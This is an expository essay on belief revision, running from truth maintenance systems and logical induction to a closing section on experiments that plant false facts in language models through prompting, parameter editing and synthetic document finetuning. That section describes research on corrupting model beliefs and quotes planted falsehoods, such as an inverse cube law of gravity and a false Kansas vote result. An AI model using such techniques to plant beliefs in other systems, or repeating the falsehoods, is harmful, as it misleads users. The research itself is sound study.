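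Johan de Kleer, a researcher at Xerox, thought that Doyle's system gave up too much at step 5. A contradiction between two assumptions shows that no conclusion should rest on both, but conclusions that rest on either alone may still be useful. Doyle's system had to keep a single consistent set of current beliefs, so it couldn't compare two rival solutions side by side. This was a serious limitation for de Kleer, who wanted programs to diagnose broken electronic circuits, which involves comparing many possible faults.

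His own system labels each conclusion with the smallest sets of assumptions that support it. When it finds a contradiction, it records the assumptions responsible as a "nogood", a set whose members cannot all be true, and removes from the labels any set that includes all of them.

| Conclusion | Label before the contradiction | Label after it |
|---|---|---|
| The lock closes at eight | {guidebook} | {guidebook} |
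| The lock closes at six | {sign} | {sign} |
| A long boat must stop at the pub | {guidebook, sign} | none |

The system withdraws only the stop at the pub. It keeps both closing times, each under its own assumption, and never combines them. If the program drops the guidebook assumption, it can use the labels to identify immediately which conclusions to ignore.

The stop at the pub may well be correct, since the contradiction was about closing times, not permits. The program drops it because a single assumption covers everything in the guidebook. If the designer had entered one assumption about the guidebook's times and another about its rules, the program would have kept the stop. A repair can therefore be more local when the designer has divided the assumptions more finely.

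### The cost of keeping track

Finer assumptions require more computation, because n assumptions have 2ⁿ possible sets. De Kleer intended his system to handle about a thousand assumptions, which is feasible because most inconsistent sets contain a small inconsistent one. If the guidebook and the sign cannot both be right, the system can rule out every set that contains both, which is a quarter of all possible sets. But he acknowledges that someone could construct problems on which the system would have to consider nearly every set.

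De Kleer's system can withdraw an assumption with little computation, but withdrawing a reason takes much more. If the program finds that it misread the sign, so the contradiction never existed, it must delete the nogood, restore any larger ones that the nogood had made redundant, and perhaps relabel every conclusion. De Kleer advises attaching an extra assumption to any doubtful reason in advance, so that the program can drop the assumption instead of the reason. In Doyle's system, removing one contradiction often created another, and a belief could switch on and off many times before everything settled. Paulokat reports in *(A)TMS in Expert Systems* that despite years of theoretical work, people who tried to connect such systems to working problem solvers met many practical difficulties.

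A reasoner also needs time to choose a repair. If her beliefs contain twenty separate conflicts, each between two beliefs, she can resolve each one by dropping either belief, which gives 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, minimal repairs. Comparing them all would be slow, and she would have to find the conflicts first. A finite base at least gives her a finite list to search, whereas a closed set is infinite.

### Harman on forgotten reasons

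People don't keep records like these. Most people who know that Canberra is the capital of Australia have no idea where they learned it. *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle, 1992) discusses the foundations approach, on which a rational person holds a belief if and only if she has a satisfactory reason for it. If that requires her to remember the reason, she should give up her belief about Canberra, along with most of what she knows.

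Harman, whose worry about clutter had led him to reject closure, also argued in *Change in View* that people neither keep track of their reasons nor ought to. He proposed that a person who has forgotten her grounds for a belief may keep it unless she has positive reason to think those grounds were bad. Balcerak Jackson, DiDomenico and Lota resist his principle of avoiding clutter in *In Defense of Clutter* (2022), but note that many epistemologists have been inclined to accept it.

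Harman tested his rule on the example of Karen, a student whose aptitude test results indicated that she was good at music and bad at history. She had done badly in music and well in history, so she concluded that her history course must have been easy. Some days later she learned that the results belonged to somebody else. If she remembers why she thought the course was easy, she should stop believing it. If she has forgotten, she can keep the belief under Harman's rule, even though nothing supports it any more.

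Psychologists have observed this problem in experiments. They told people that they had done well or badly at a task, and then explained that the scores were invented. Many of them went on rating their own ability as if the scores had been real. Harman's rule is sensible for someone with a limited memory, but anyone who follows it can't be sure that a repair has reached everything that depended on the mistake. A computer can store reasons easily, so it has less reason to discard them, though the recalculation still takes computing time.

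Pollock and Gillies side with the record-keepers in *Belief Revision and Epistemology*. They argue that a theory of revision cannot work if it considers only a person's beliefs and their logical relations, and that it must also consider the arguments behind those beliefs. *On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision*, however, presents a proof that the two kinds of theory are mathematically equivalent. That result fits the case of Abe and Bob, because a theory of closed sets can distinguish them by assigning them different rules for choosing. But someone still has to supply those rules, and the obvious way to find the right ones is to ask what each man's reasons were.

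### Uranus and Mercury

Records narrow the search to a set of suspects. An engineer can use failure rates to choose among them. De Kleer and Williams (1987) added probabilities to the assumption-based system so that it could identify which component of a device had probably failed. The same reasoning applies to the lock. Suppose that one guidebook in ten and one sign in a hundred give the wrong closing time, and that these errors are independent. The probability that at least one of the two is wrong is 1 − 0.9 × 0.99, or 0.109. If the boatman knows only that at least one is wrong, the probability that the guidebook is wrong is 0.1/0.109, or about 92 per cent, compared with about 9 per cent for the sign. The figures add up to slightly more than 100 per cent because both may be wrong.

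De Kleer and Williams compare an engineer looking for a broken part with a scientist refining a theory. But scientists, unlike engineers, have no table of failure rates for laws of nature. This makes their task much harder, as two episodes in astronomy show.

In 1821 the French astronomer Alexis Bouvard published tables of the motion of Uranus. He couldn't fit one orbit to both the recent observations and the older ones, made before astronomers knew Uranus was a planet. He blamed the older observations and left them out, but Uranus soon strayed from his tables. The prediction depended on the observations, the calculations, Newton's law of gravity, and the assumption that astronomers knew of every body large enough to matter. George Airy, the Astronomer Royal, wondered whether the law might fail slightly at such a distance. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England independently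 blamed that last assumption, and each calculated where an unknown planet would have to be. On 23 September 1846 Johann Galle, observing from Berlin, found Neptune within one degree of the place Le Verrier had predicted.

Le Verrier then turned to Mercury. Its orbit is an ellipse that slowly turns, mainly because other planets pull on it. In 1859 he reported that it was turning faster than Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers later put the excess at about 43 arcseconds (0.012 degrees) a century. Le Verrier again proposed unseen matter, now inside Mercury's orbit. A country doctor named Edmond Lescarbault said he had seen a small dark disc cross the Sun, and Le Verrier accepted this as a new planet, which became known as Vulcan. Astronomers searched for it for decades, including during total eclipses, but it does not exist.

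Others tried different repairs. The American astronomer Asaph Hall suggested in 1894 that gravity weakens with distance raised to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. That would account for Mercury, but better calculations of the Moon's motion later ruled it out. Hugo Seeliger, who had found the hidden contradiction in Newtonian cosmology, blamed dust near the Sun. In November 1915 Albert Einstein showed that under general relativity, his new theory of gravity, Mercury's orbit turns an extra 0.1035 arcseconds or so each time the planet goes round, which adds up to 43 arcseconds over the roughly 415 orbits it makes in a century. His theory had no adjustable number like Hall's exponent, which Hall had chosen to fit Mercury.

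Gärdenfors's advice to keep laws and give up isolated facts leads to the right repair for Uranus but the wrong one for Mercury. Le Verrier's approach to Mercury in 1859 was reasonable, since it had worked for Uranus thirteen years earlier. He could learn whether each repair was right only by testing it, and astronomers could do that by looking for the predicted planet. They couldn't tell what was wrong from the size of the anomaly either. Explaining a discrepancy of only 43 arcseconds a century took a new account of space and time.

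A truth maintenance system would have had trouble with both Uranus and Mercury. It can trace a contradiction only to assumptions that someone has entered, and people tend to assume "there are no large planets beyond Uranus" without writing it down. Even with a complete list of assumptions, withdrawing Newton's law would have left astronomers with no theory of gravity, because contraction can remove a law but can't invent a replacement such as general relativity. Until general relativity was developed, astronomers kept using Newton's theory and tolerated the anomaly in Mercury's orbit for more than fifty years. This was reasonable, because the theory worked very well elsewhere and they had nothing better.

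### When a fault counts against the method

Removing the false belief is not always enough, because the method that produced it may have produced others. A false belief should lower confidence in its method to the extent that a bad method would have been more likely than a good one to produce it. That loss of confidence should extend only to other beliefs from the same method.

How someone found a mistake makes a large difference to what can be inferred from it. Suppose the historian took all hundred claims in her book from one clerk's register. She thinks there is a 95 per cent chance that the register is sound, with 1 entry in 100 wrong, and a 5 per cent chance that it was carelessly kept, with 20 in 100 wrong. If a reader checks the whole book and tells her only that it contains at least one mistake, she learns little about the register. A book based on a sound register would still contain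 a mistake about 63 per cent of the time, so the probability that the register was carelessly kept rises only from 5 to about 8 per cent.

Now suppose she checks one claim at random and finds it wrong. A careless register is twenty times as likely as a sound one to give this result, so the probability that it is careless rises to about 51 per cent. Her credence in each of the other claims should fall from about 98 per cent to about 89 per cent. If full belief requires a credence of 95 per cent, she should stop fully believing every claim in the book that she hasn't checked separately, even though she has found only one error.

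Someone who learns that a book about Cleopatra is a novel has an even stronger reason to drop the beliefs they took from it, because a novelist can invent children for her without making a mistake. But a misprinted date in a careful biography is a reason to correct only the date.

Repeated repairs to the same method also suggest that the method itself may be at fault, particularly if each repair explains a single failure and leads to no successful predictions. Newtonian astronomy succeeded when it predicted an unseen planet that was then observed. If astronomers had needed another unseen planet for every anomaly and never found one, they would have had good reason to suspect Newton's law of gravity much sooner.

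De Kleer's system makes an exception for contradictions that rest on no assumptions. It reports them to its user as errors and does not attempt a repair. Withdrawing assumptions couldn't help, because the fault must lie in what the program treats as certain or in the rules it reasons by. A person has no user to report to, so she would have to consider whether her own logic was sound.

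## Uncertainty about what one's own beliefs imply

The laws of probability don't allow someone to doubt her own logic. To be coherent, she must give every logical truth a credence of 1, including truths that nobody has proved. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues illustrate this in *Logical Induction* (2016) with the claim that the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from arithmetic alone, so anything implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. She can't be surer of one claim than of another that it implies, so she has to be as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. If the claim is false, she has to be certain that it's false. Either way, she can't have a credence of 0.1, which most people would think sensible before doing the calculation.

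A coherent reasoner must already be certain of everything its beliefs logically imply, which philosophers call the problem of logical omniscience. The problem concerns only logical uncertainty, the kind that thinking alone could resolve. Someone has this kind of uncertainty if she knows a computer's program and input but hasn't worked out what it will print. If the input depends on a coin toss she didn't see, no amount of thinking will tell her how the coin landed. Mathematicians are often logically uncertain. When Yitang Zhang proved a limit on certain gaps between prime numbers, Garrabrant and his colleagues were tempted to become more confident that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by only 2. A coherent reasoner would have learned nothing from Zhang's proof, because it would already have been certain of his theorem.

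The betting argument for coherence is partly why uncertainty about logical facts is treated as irrational. As the philosopher Ellery Eells noted, a bookmaker can exploit someone because he knows a logical fact that she doesn't. Suppose her credence that a particular digit of a number is 7 is 0.1, and he has calculated that it is 7. He can buy a ticket from her for 10p that pays £1 if the digit is 7. She is certain to lose 90p, though her only fault is that she hasn't done the calculation.

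### Early attempts to make room for doubt

The British statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem by 1950 and proposed a weaker kind of coherence for reasoners with limited time. He later wrote of "dynamic probabilities", which can change through thinking alone. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) repeats the point that such estimates cannot obey the standard axioms of probability, because obeying them takes computation. Good also distinguished perfect rationality, which he called type I, from type II rationality, which applies to the reasoning process itself. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* mentions that he applied type II rationality to chess programs. A chess player with ten minutes left can't examine every line, so how well she plays depends partly on which lines she thinks are worth the time.

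In 1967 Ian Hacking suggested relaxing the rule that if P implies Q, a person must be at least as sure of Q as she is of P. Under his version, the rule applies only once she has proved the implication. This allows for her ignorance but leaves open what credences she should have before then. Suppose a slow program will print a single number, and consider the claims that it will print 0 and that it will print 1. She can see without running the program that they can't both be true. Her credences in them should therefore add up to no more than 1 long before she can find out which, if either, is true.

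In 1983 Daniel Garber proposed that a reasoner could be unsure whether a theory implies a piece of evidence, so that learning that it does could make her more confident in the theory. He wanted to explain why astronomers took general relativity's account of the old anomaly in Mercury's orbit as strong evidence for the theory. A coherent reasoner in 1914 would already have been certain of the anomaly and of what the theory implied, so without Garber's change, Einstein's calculation could not have made her more confident in it.

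### A flawless reasoner who doubts herself

Good, Hacking and Garber made allowances for people who haven't worked everything out. Christensen (2007), in *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?*, argues that even a reasoner who makes no mistakes should have some doubts about her logic. In his opening example, he has proved a complicated theorem, T, and checked the proof several times. He still shouldn't bet his house against a nickel that T is true, because he has made mistakes balancing his chequebook even after repeated checks. Let M be the claim that a slip in his reasoning has led him to believe T when T is false. If his credence in M is 0.001, his credence in T can be at most 0.999. But T is a truth of logic, so coherence requires a credence of 1.

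Christensen might reply that his proof of T is also a proof that M is false. But suppose a trusted colleague tells him that their friend Jocko has been slipping a drug into people's coffee. The drug makes 99 per cent of people prone to errors in reasoning, and most of them notice nothing except sweaty palms. Christensen has just had coffee with Jocko, and his palms are sweaty. If half of what drugged people think they have proved is false, his credence in T should drop to about 0.5. He may be among the unaffected 1 per cent, and his proof may be perfect, but it would be absurd to cite the proof as evidence that the drug hadn't affected him. If the reply fails here, it is hard to see why it should work when the grounds for doubt are weaker.

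An ideal reasoner never makes such slips, but she may not know that about herself. Her evidence is limited, and a perfect record so far doesn't rule out a future mistake. She also can't rely on how clear a claim seems, because a drug could make a falsehood seem just as clear.

Christensen argues that she cannot reasonably be certain of each theorem while doubting her reliability in general. If she had considered 10,000 theorems and was certain that she had made no mistake about any of them, she would have to think that she was extraordinarily reliable or extraordinarily lucky, and she has no independent evidence of either. Using the theorems themselves as evidence would be like reading a fuel gauge, concluding that the tank holds that much, and then treating the match as evidence that the gauge is accurate.

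Jordan Howard Sobel argued that ideal reasoners are certain of their own coherence, partly because a bookmaker can profit from a reasoner who has doubts about hers. She will accept a bet that loses her money if she is coherent, as long as it pays enough if she isn't. Christensen answers that she loses this bet only because she happens to be coherent, whereas in a true Dutch book the loss follows from logic alone.

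He concludes that, with limited evidence, she can't satisfy three ideals at once: her credences should be coherent, her opinions about herself should fit her evidence, and her confidence in a conclusion should reflect her confidence in the reasoning behind it. The "Murphy's Law" of his title is that if something could have gone wrong in her thinking about T, then something has. Either she is certain of T and has ignored the possibility of error, or she is uncertain and has violated the laws of probability.

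A credence of 1 in T is more accurate than 0.999 in every possible case, since T is true in all of them. But this defense of coherence doesn't help someone who has just heard about Jocko, because she is no longer sure that T is a truth of logic. Christensen still considers coherence an ideal, but one that other ideals can outweigh, just as a scientist may give up some simplicity in a theory for a better fit with the data. So becoming more coherent isn't always more rational.

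His example is also a problem for conditionalization, the standard way of learning from evidence. If a coherent reasoner's credence in T is 1, conditionalization keeps it at 1 whatever she learns, including the news about the coffee. Garber's method would let her be unsure whether the sentence expressing T is true. But Garber still assumes that she is certain of the simplest logical truths, and Christensen sees no reason why Jocko's drug would leave her judgment of those unaffected. He also worries that the method would treat good and bad reasoning alike. Suppose Cherry reaches a conclusion by flawless steps and Kelly reaches it by blunders, and both have the same modest evidence of their own reliability. Cherry's confidence seems more rational, but a rule based only on whether someone seems to have a proof would treat them equally.

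### Credences as market prices

Garrabrant and his colleagues at MIRI weakened the betting argument by considering only bookmakers who use reasonably quick methods, since one with unlimited computing power can take money from anybody who is unsure about arithmetic. They call the resulting standard the logical induction criterion.

- A market gives a price between 0 and 1 to every statement in a formal language, and may change the prices each day. The price on day n is the reasoner's credence that day. A share in a statement pays £1 if the statement is true.
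- A deductive process produces a growing list of proved statements. On day n, for example, it might contain every theorem of arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.
- A trader is a strategy that looks at the prices so far and decides what to buy and sell on day n. The reasoner has to accept every trade at the listed prices. A trader is efficient if the time it takes to decide grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n¹⁰.
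- A plausible world on day n is a way of marking statements true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything on the list true. Each plausible world gives a value for the trader's holdings.

A trader exploits the market if these values, across all days, never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit. If no efficient trader exploits the market, the market satisfies the criterion and the reasoner is a logical inductor.

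Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50p, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem appears on the list on day 30, the trader has spent £15 by then, the most it has ever risked, and its 30 shares are now worth £30. The trader goes on making 50p a day forever, so this market fails.

The same method detects inconsistent credences. Suppose P implies Q, but the market prices P at 0.70 and Q at 0.50. A trader who sells a share in P and buys a share in Q is immediately 20p ahead.

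| P | Q | Trader pays out on P | Trader collects on Q | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | £1 | £1 | £0.20 |
| False | True | £0 | £1 | £1.20 |
| False | False | £0 | £0 | £0.20 |

If P were true and Q false, the trader would lose 80p, but the implication rules this out. Once the deductive process has proved the implication, the trader can make at least 20p on any day when the gap is this wide. If that happened on infinitely many days, its profit would have no limit, so in a logical inductor the gap must eventually close and stay closed. The gap could still last a thousand days, because that would cost the reasoner a finite sum, which the criterion allows.

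### Finding the prices

Garrabrant and his colleagues proved that a computer program can satisfy the criterion for any deductive process. Their method requires traders to adjust their orders smoothly as prices change. This restriction matters for sentences such as one that is true if and only if its own price is below 50p. Buyers of that sentence profit if the price is below 50p, and sellers profit otherwise. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50p would therefore profit at any price the program set. If its orders change smoothly, there is some price at which it neither buys nor sells.

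The program combines the orders of traders from a list of all efficient traders into those of one large trader, adding more traders each day. It then looks for prices at which the large trader would neither buy nor sell. Each trader has a limited budget, so one that keeps losing money eventually drops out, while one that has made money can place bigger orders.

A toy market in a single statement, priced at p, shows the effect. One trader thinks 0.6 is the right price and orders 0.6 − p shares, where a negative number means selling. A second trader thinks 0.4 is right and orders 0.4 − p. At a price of 0.5, the first buys a tenth of a share and the second sells a tenth, so the orders cancel. If the first trader has done well and now trades three times as much, the orders cancel at 0.55.

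### What a logical inductor learns

No efficient trader can exploit the market, so any quick method of spotting a persistent mistake in the prices must eventually stop working. Garrabrant and his colleagues derive their results from this. The price of each statement settles, because otherwise a trader could keep buying when the price was low and selling when it was high. These final prices are coherent, with a price of 1 for every provable statement and 0 for every refutable one.

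The reasoner can also become confident of claims before they are proved. Suppose a program always prints 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof of this, so the only way to check the claim for a particular number is to run the program, which may take a million days. A trader could buy the claim about the nth number whenever its price was below 95p, wait for the proof, and repeat the trade, never risking more than £1. A logical inductor must therefore learn the pattern, and in the long run its credence in the nth claim is close to 1 by day n. It also learns that the three possible answers exclude one another, and its credences in them come to add up to almost exactly 1, even when it can't tell which is right. Garrabrant and his colleagues compare this with the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

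When the reasoner can find no pattern, it relies on frequencies. For example, if no quick method predicts distant digits of π, it eventually assigns a credence of about 0.1 to each such digit being a 7.

The reasoner is also well calibrated, in a limited sense. Suppose it gives a credence of about 0.8 to infinitely many statements in a series that a program can quickly write down and the prover will eventually decide. If the proportion of these statements that are true converges, it converges to about 80 per cent. Sometimes it never converges. For example, suppose the statements come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and those in each group are all true or all false depending on whether one remote digit of π is even. A credence of 0.5 in each statement is sensible. But if the group of 1,000 turns out to be true, at least 90 per cent of the first 1,111 statements are true, and the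 reasoner looks badly calibrated even though its credences were right.

The reasoner can also consider whether its own theory contains a contradiction. If the theory is consistent, the reasoner becomes nearly sure by day n that no proof of a contradiction has n symbols or fewer. The same is true for 10ⁿ symbols, or any other limit that a program can calculate from n. A program that assumed every theory was consistent until somebody refuted it would do as well on this test, but it would also trust inconsistent theories until they were refuted. A logical inductor learns to distrust the inconsistent theories in any series that a program can quickly list, often long before anyone could find the contradictions.

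A logical inductor never becomes certain that its theory is consistent. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent theory of arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, and a logical inductor's credence in a statement its theory can't prove settles below 1. Like the historian who believes each claim in her book but doubts that all of them are true, the inductor comes to accept each theorem its prover produces but keeps some doubt about the whole theory.

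Finally, a logical inductor learns to trust its later credences more than its present ones. People usually do the same with a hard problem they have only started thinking about. This trust is difficult to capture with proofs alone, because strong forms of self-trust are impossible in formal proof systems. The result assumes that the reasoner keeps using the same method. Someone who has drunk Jocko's coffee has good reason to trust her thinking over the next few hours less than her thinking that morning.

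### What a contradiction does to the prices

When a belief revision system finds a contradiction, it must decide which belief to give up. In a logical inductor, credences are market prices, so some trader can profit when they conflict, and the trader's orders then push the prices toward agreement. The reasoner can continue without deciding at once which credence was wrong.

How far each price moves depends on how wealthy its supporters are. Take P at 0.70 and Q at 0.50 again. Suppose the traders who support P's price are three times as wealthy as those who support Q's, and order 3 × (0.7 − p) shares of P at a price of p, while Q's supporters order 0.5 − q shares of Q at a price of q. A third trader notices that P implies Q, and sells P and buys Q until the prices are equal. The orders balance at 0.65, after the third trader has sold 0.15 shares of P and bought 0.15 of Q, so P's price falls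 by 0.05 and Q's rises by 0.15. Methods that have done well in the past therefore have more influence on the repair, much as Joshua was right to keep his credence in heads and change the other one.

The repair is also provisional. If P later turns out to be false, the traders who supported it lose money, and the method that led them to the mistake has less influence on the next disagreement. The historian had to make this adjustment herself by working out how far to distrust her clerk's register.

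The same holds if somebody damages the prices directly. Garrabrant and his colleagues point out that a logical inductor would still be a logical inductor if someone set all its prices to zero on the 23rd day. If its developers made it accept 222 + 222 = 555 for a week, it would still eventually correct the mistake. This is probably the closest anyone has come to proving the prediction that a capable mind can't keep a local inconsistency. The result covers inconsistencies that the prover will expose and that a quick method can find, and it doesn't limit how long the correction may take.

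### When the theorem-prover contradicts itself

The result is different if the developers put the false sum into the deductive process instead. Traders are paid according to what that process proves, so the market treats its list as certain. The definition allows the list to contain any statements, and a logical inductor exists for every such list. But the results about what logical inductors learn assume that the underlying theory is consistent.

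Suppose that on day 100 the list comes to include both P and not-P. No way of marking statements true or false can respect "not" and make both true, so from then on there are no plausible worlds in which to value a trader's holdings. Only the values through day 99 count, and these have an upper limit because any trader has made only finitely many trades by then. No trader therefore exploits the market, whatever the prices are, so every market satisfies the criterion, including one that prices everything at zero forever.

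The contradiction causes a different form of explosion, in which the reasoner is allowed to believe anything rather than forced to believe everything. The program would still produce prices each day, and they might be sensible, but the criterion would no longer give a reason to trust them.

A designer could avoid this by listing only reports, such as "the prover has printed P". The reports that it has printed P and that it has printed not-P can both be true, as with the entries about the milk in Belnap's database. But some part of the machine must still decide when a share in P itself pays out, and that part will need the same trust that the prover had. Christensen's worry about Jocko applies to that part, and logical induction does not resolve it.

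### Impractical running times

Even with a consistent prover, the program is unusable as it stands. Garrabrant and his colleagues say that it wastes resources and that their results either hold only in the limit or come with poor guarantees of how soon they take effect. They prove that the reasoner's errors on a pattern will fall below any chosen threshold after some day N, but N may be enormous. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* criticizes the theory for giving neither a useful estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a task nor an upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do.

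No computable method can be coherent in the limit and also become certain that every number has some property as it checks more and more numbers, though one might want a reasoner to do both. A logical inductor also doesn't choose which questions to work on. It keeps revising its beliefs about all of mathematics, even when an engineer wants it to spend its time on one girder. A shorter paper, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), adds that it isn't very clear how the program updates its beliefs. An engineer could therefore see that a belief had changed without easily finding out why.

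### Learning which advice to follow

A machine also has to act, and logical induction doesn't include a method for choosing actions. If the machine used the prices as probabilities and chose the action with the best expected result, it would need to estimate what would happen if it did things it won't in fact do, and those estimates are never tested.

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, therefore start with decisions. Their agent faces a series of choices, and after each one it learns only the reward for the option it took. It considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward between 0 and 1. They call the agent rational if it meets two conditions. First, in the long run, its estimates must not be higher on average than the rewards it gets. Second, if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent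 expects, the agent must keep testing it, and may keep rejecting it only if the total amount by which rewards on those tests fall short of the hypothesis's promises grows without limit.

In one of their examples, an agent chooses between a bet that pays 1 if the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π is 1 and nothing if it is 0, and a certain payment of 0.6. The only guidance in standard decision theory is to work out the digit, which is hopeless. If such digits are unpredictable in practice, an agent that meets the two conditions on a long series of these choices learns that the bet is worth about 0.5 and nearly always takes the 0.6.

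In another example, which involves self-reference, one option pays 0.5 for certain, and the other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and nothing otherwise. An agent that knew every logical fact would know its own choice in advance. It could then do better by choosing the other option, but that choice would contradict what it knew. Oesterheld and his colleagues' agent learns to accept the 0.5 by finding that the second option pays nothing whenever it takes it, without trying to deduce its choice in advance.

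One way to build such an agent is to hold an auction among hypotheses. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, but it can't bid more than its wealth. The winner makes the choice, pays its bid, and keeps the reward that follows. Suppose a hypothesis with a wealth of 2 always promises 0.9 but delivers 0.5. It loses 0.4 each time it wins, so after three wins it has 0.8 left and can no longer bid 0.9. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance that shrinks over time but adds up without limit, so one that failed early can still get another chance.

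A broken promise has much the same effect on this agent as a conflict in the market. The method responsible loses influence, and the agent goes on choosing. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the agent can easily identify an option that always guarantees some amount, it will average at least that amount in the long run. It therefore avoids Dutch books in the limit. They leave open whether some version of their criterion would also make the agent's opinions coherent in the way a logical inductor's are.

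### How much a self-correcting machine could use

Both theories describe machines that can allow for their own errors and still act or form opinions, which is more than Loosemore expected of a machine that reasons by logic. A machine that trusts its later credences also has a reason to think longer before doing something irreversible, at least when waiting would do little harm. But it expects to improve its knowledge, and better knowledge wouldn't correct a faulty goal like the formula for benevolence that one of Loosemore's critics imagined.

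The theories also require the machine to do more computation than the methods it judges. Oesterheld and his colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no agent can satisfy their criterion for every hypothesis that runs within a given time limit while staying within that limit itself. Their auction needs only slightly more time as the limit grows, but a machine using it still can't assess every rival as fast as itself, so it might never discover a mistake that only such a rival would reveal.

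## Whether language models integrate a false belief or isolate it

Logical inductors are mostly theoretical, but researchers can plant a falsehood in a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and observe what happens. Yudkowsky and Soares's flat-earth argument implies that a model can come to believe such a falsehood but will stop believing it as it gets better at thinking. Experiments mostly support the first claim but have hardly tested the second.

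### What it takes for a language model to believe something

A language model is a network with millions or billions of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts until the network predicts text well. Researchers have to infer its beliefs from what it does. Asking it directly isn't enough, since a model could answer 555 when asked for a number but use 444 in its calculations. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, say that a model believes a fact if it behaves as if it believes it.

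Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, use a more detailed standard called belief depth. A planted fact has depth to the extent that it works like the facts a model learned in its original training. The model should use the fact in tasks that never mention it, and hold to it under scrutiny and argument. The model's internal activity should also resemble its activity when it processes a true statement. This standard is close to Elga and Rayo's account of belief and also makes belief a matter of degree.

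Researchers examine the internal activity with a probe. They record the numbers inside the network as it reads many true and false statements, then fit a simple formula that separates the two groups. The formula then classifies new statements as true or false. A probe can show that the network's internal activity differs between true and false statements, but not that the network uses this difference.

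### Planting twenty-four falsehoods

Slocum and colleagues wrote 24 false facts and planted them one at a time in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They sorted the facts into four classes by initial plausibility. Two of the classes depend on the model's cutoff, the date its training text ends.

| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Subtle | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air |
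| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 |
| After the cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |

Each fact came with several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true, because a bare claim leaves too much open. If gravity follows an inverse cube law, for instance, someone has to say whether a year is still the same length. (In real physics the planets couldn't keep stable orbits under such a law.)

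The researchers compared three ways of planting a fact. In prompting, they put a persuasive text in front of every conversation and left the model's parameters unchanged. They picked the best of 20 texts written by another model. In direct editing, they used AlphaEdit to change selected parameters so that the model linked a subject with a new object, such as the baking temperature of a cake with 450°F instead of 350°F. In synthetic document finetuning, they trained the model further on generated texts that assumed the claim was true. For each fact, they used 40,000 articles, textbook passages and similar texts, totaling about 20 million words and word-parts, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

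Direct editing did badly on almost every test. It often instilled one consequence of a fact without the others. Prompting and finetuning both did well at first, and their results differed only when the researchers challenged the beliefs.

### Falsehoods that spread

Slocum and colleagues tested how far each falsehood affected a model's other answers by setting tasks, asking about consequences, and requesting rough estimates of quantities several steps removed from the false fact. For the cake falsehood, they asked for smart-oven code and an estimate of a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last at a given heat. Another model had learned from invented research that traders are unconsciously drawn to prices in Fibonacci ratios. When asked how much tuition revenue certain graduate programmes earn, it cited that research to explain why the programmes had grown.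 The gravity falsehood even affected estimates of the chance of finding planets around other stars. All the training documents were in English, but the models gave the false answers just as readily in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

Prompted models did much of this too, but they dropped the false claim when challenged. In August 2022 Kansas voters rejected an amendment removing abortion rights from the state constitution, with 59 per cent against. In the false version given to the models, it passed by 52 to 48. The researchers told both models that they had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense. The prompted model gave the real result, and the finetuned model repeated the false one. The researchers then showed the finetuned model its own answer, said that a different model with some false beliefs had written it, and asked what was wrong. It questioned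 a minor detail, whether a six-week abortion ban had taken effect, and again concluded that the amendment had passed.

Finetuned beliefs also mostly survived a four-turn debate with another model. When researchers pointed out a known fact that conflicted with the planted belief, the models tended to say that the matter required a nuanced understanding, and kept both beliefs. Detailed contrary evidence from a simulated web search was much more effective against the planted beliefs. But false search results swayed the original model about as strongly, so the models seem to be deferring to the search results more than repairing a contradiction.

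Longer reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues planted six falsehoods in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens (words or parts of words). It switched between the truth and the falsehood partway through in at most 10 per cent of cases, and on the more plausible falsehoods the switches were usually from the truth to the falsehood.

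The researchers tested whether the finetuned models were only pretending, like Norby's listener who talks as if the man's tooth were gold. For comparison, they told the original model to pretend that a falsehood was true. It did so convincingly until they gave it situations in which the wrong answer would hurt someone, and then it often reverted to the truth. On the subtle falsehoods and those about events before the cutoff, the finetuned models kept to the falsehood far more often, so they were not pretending in the way the original model did when told to.

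How far a falsehood spread also depended on how varied the training documents were. The researchers kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied how many different instructions were used to generate them. A model trained on paraphrases of one text answered direct questions roughly as well as a model trained on varied documents, but it used the falsehood much less in indirect reasoning. So the same model can integrate a falsehood well or keep it fairly isolated, depending on the documents used to train it.

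### A model that uses a law and calls it false

The models' belief in the egregious falsehoods was brittle. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but when the researchers asked it to criticise a text stating that law, it correctly identified the law as false. This is among the clearest local inconsistencies anyone has produced in a language model. As with Lewis's two maps of Princeton, which belief was in use depended on the kind of task. Neither prompting nor finetuning did well at getting models to choose these falsehoods when the researchers presented the true and false accounts together and asked which was right.

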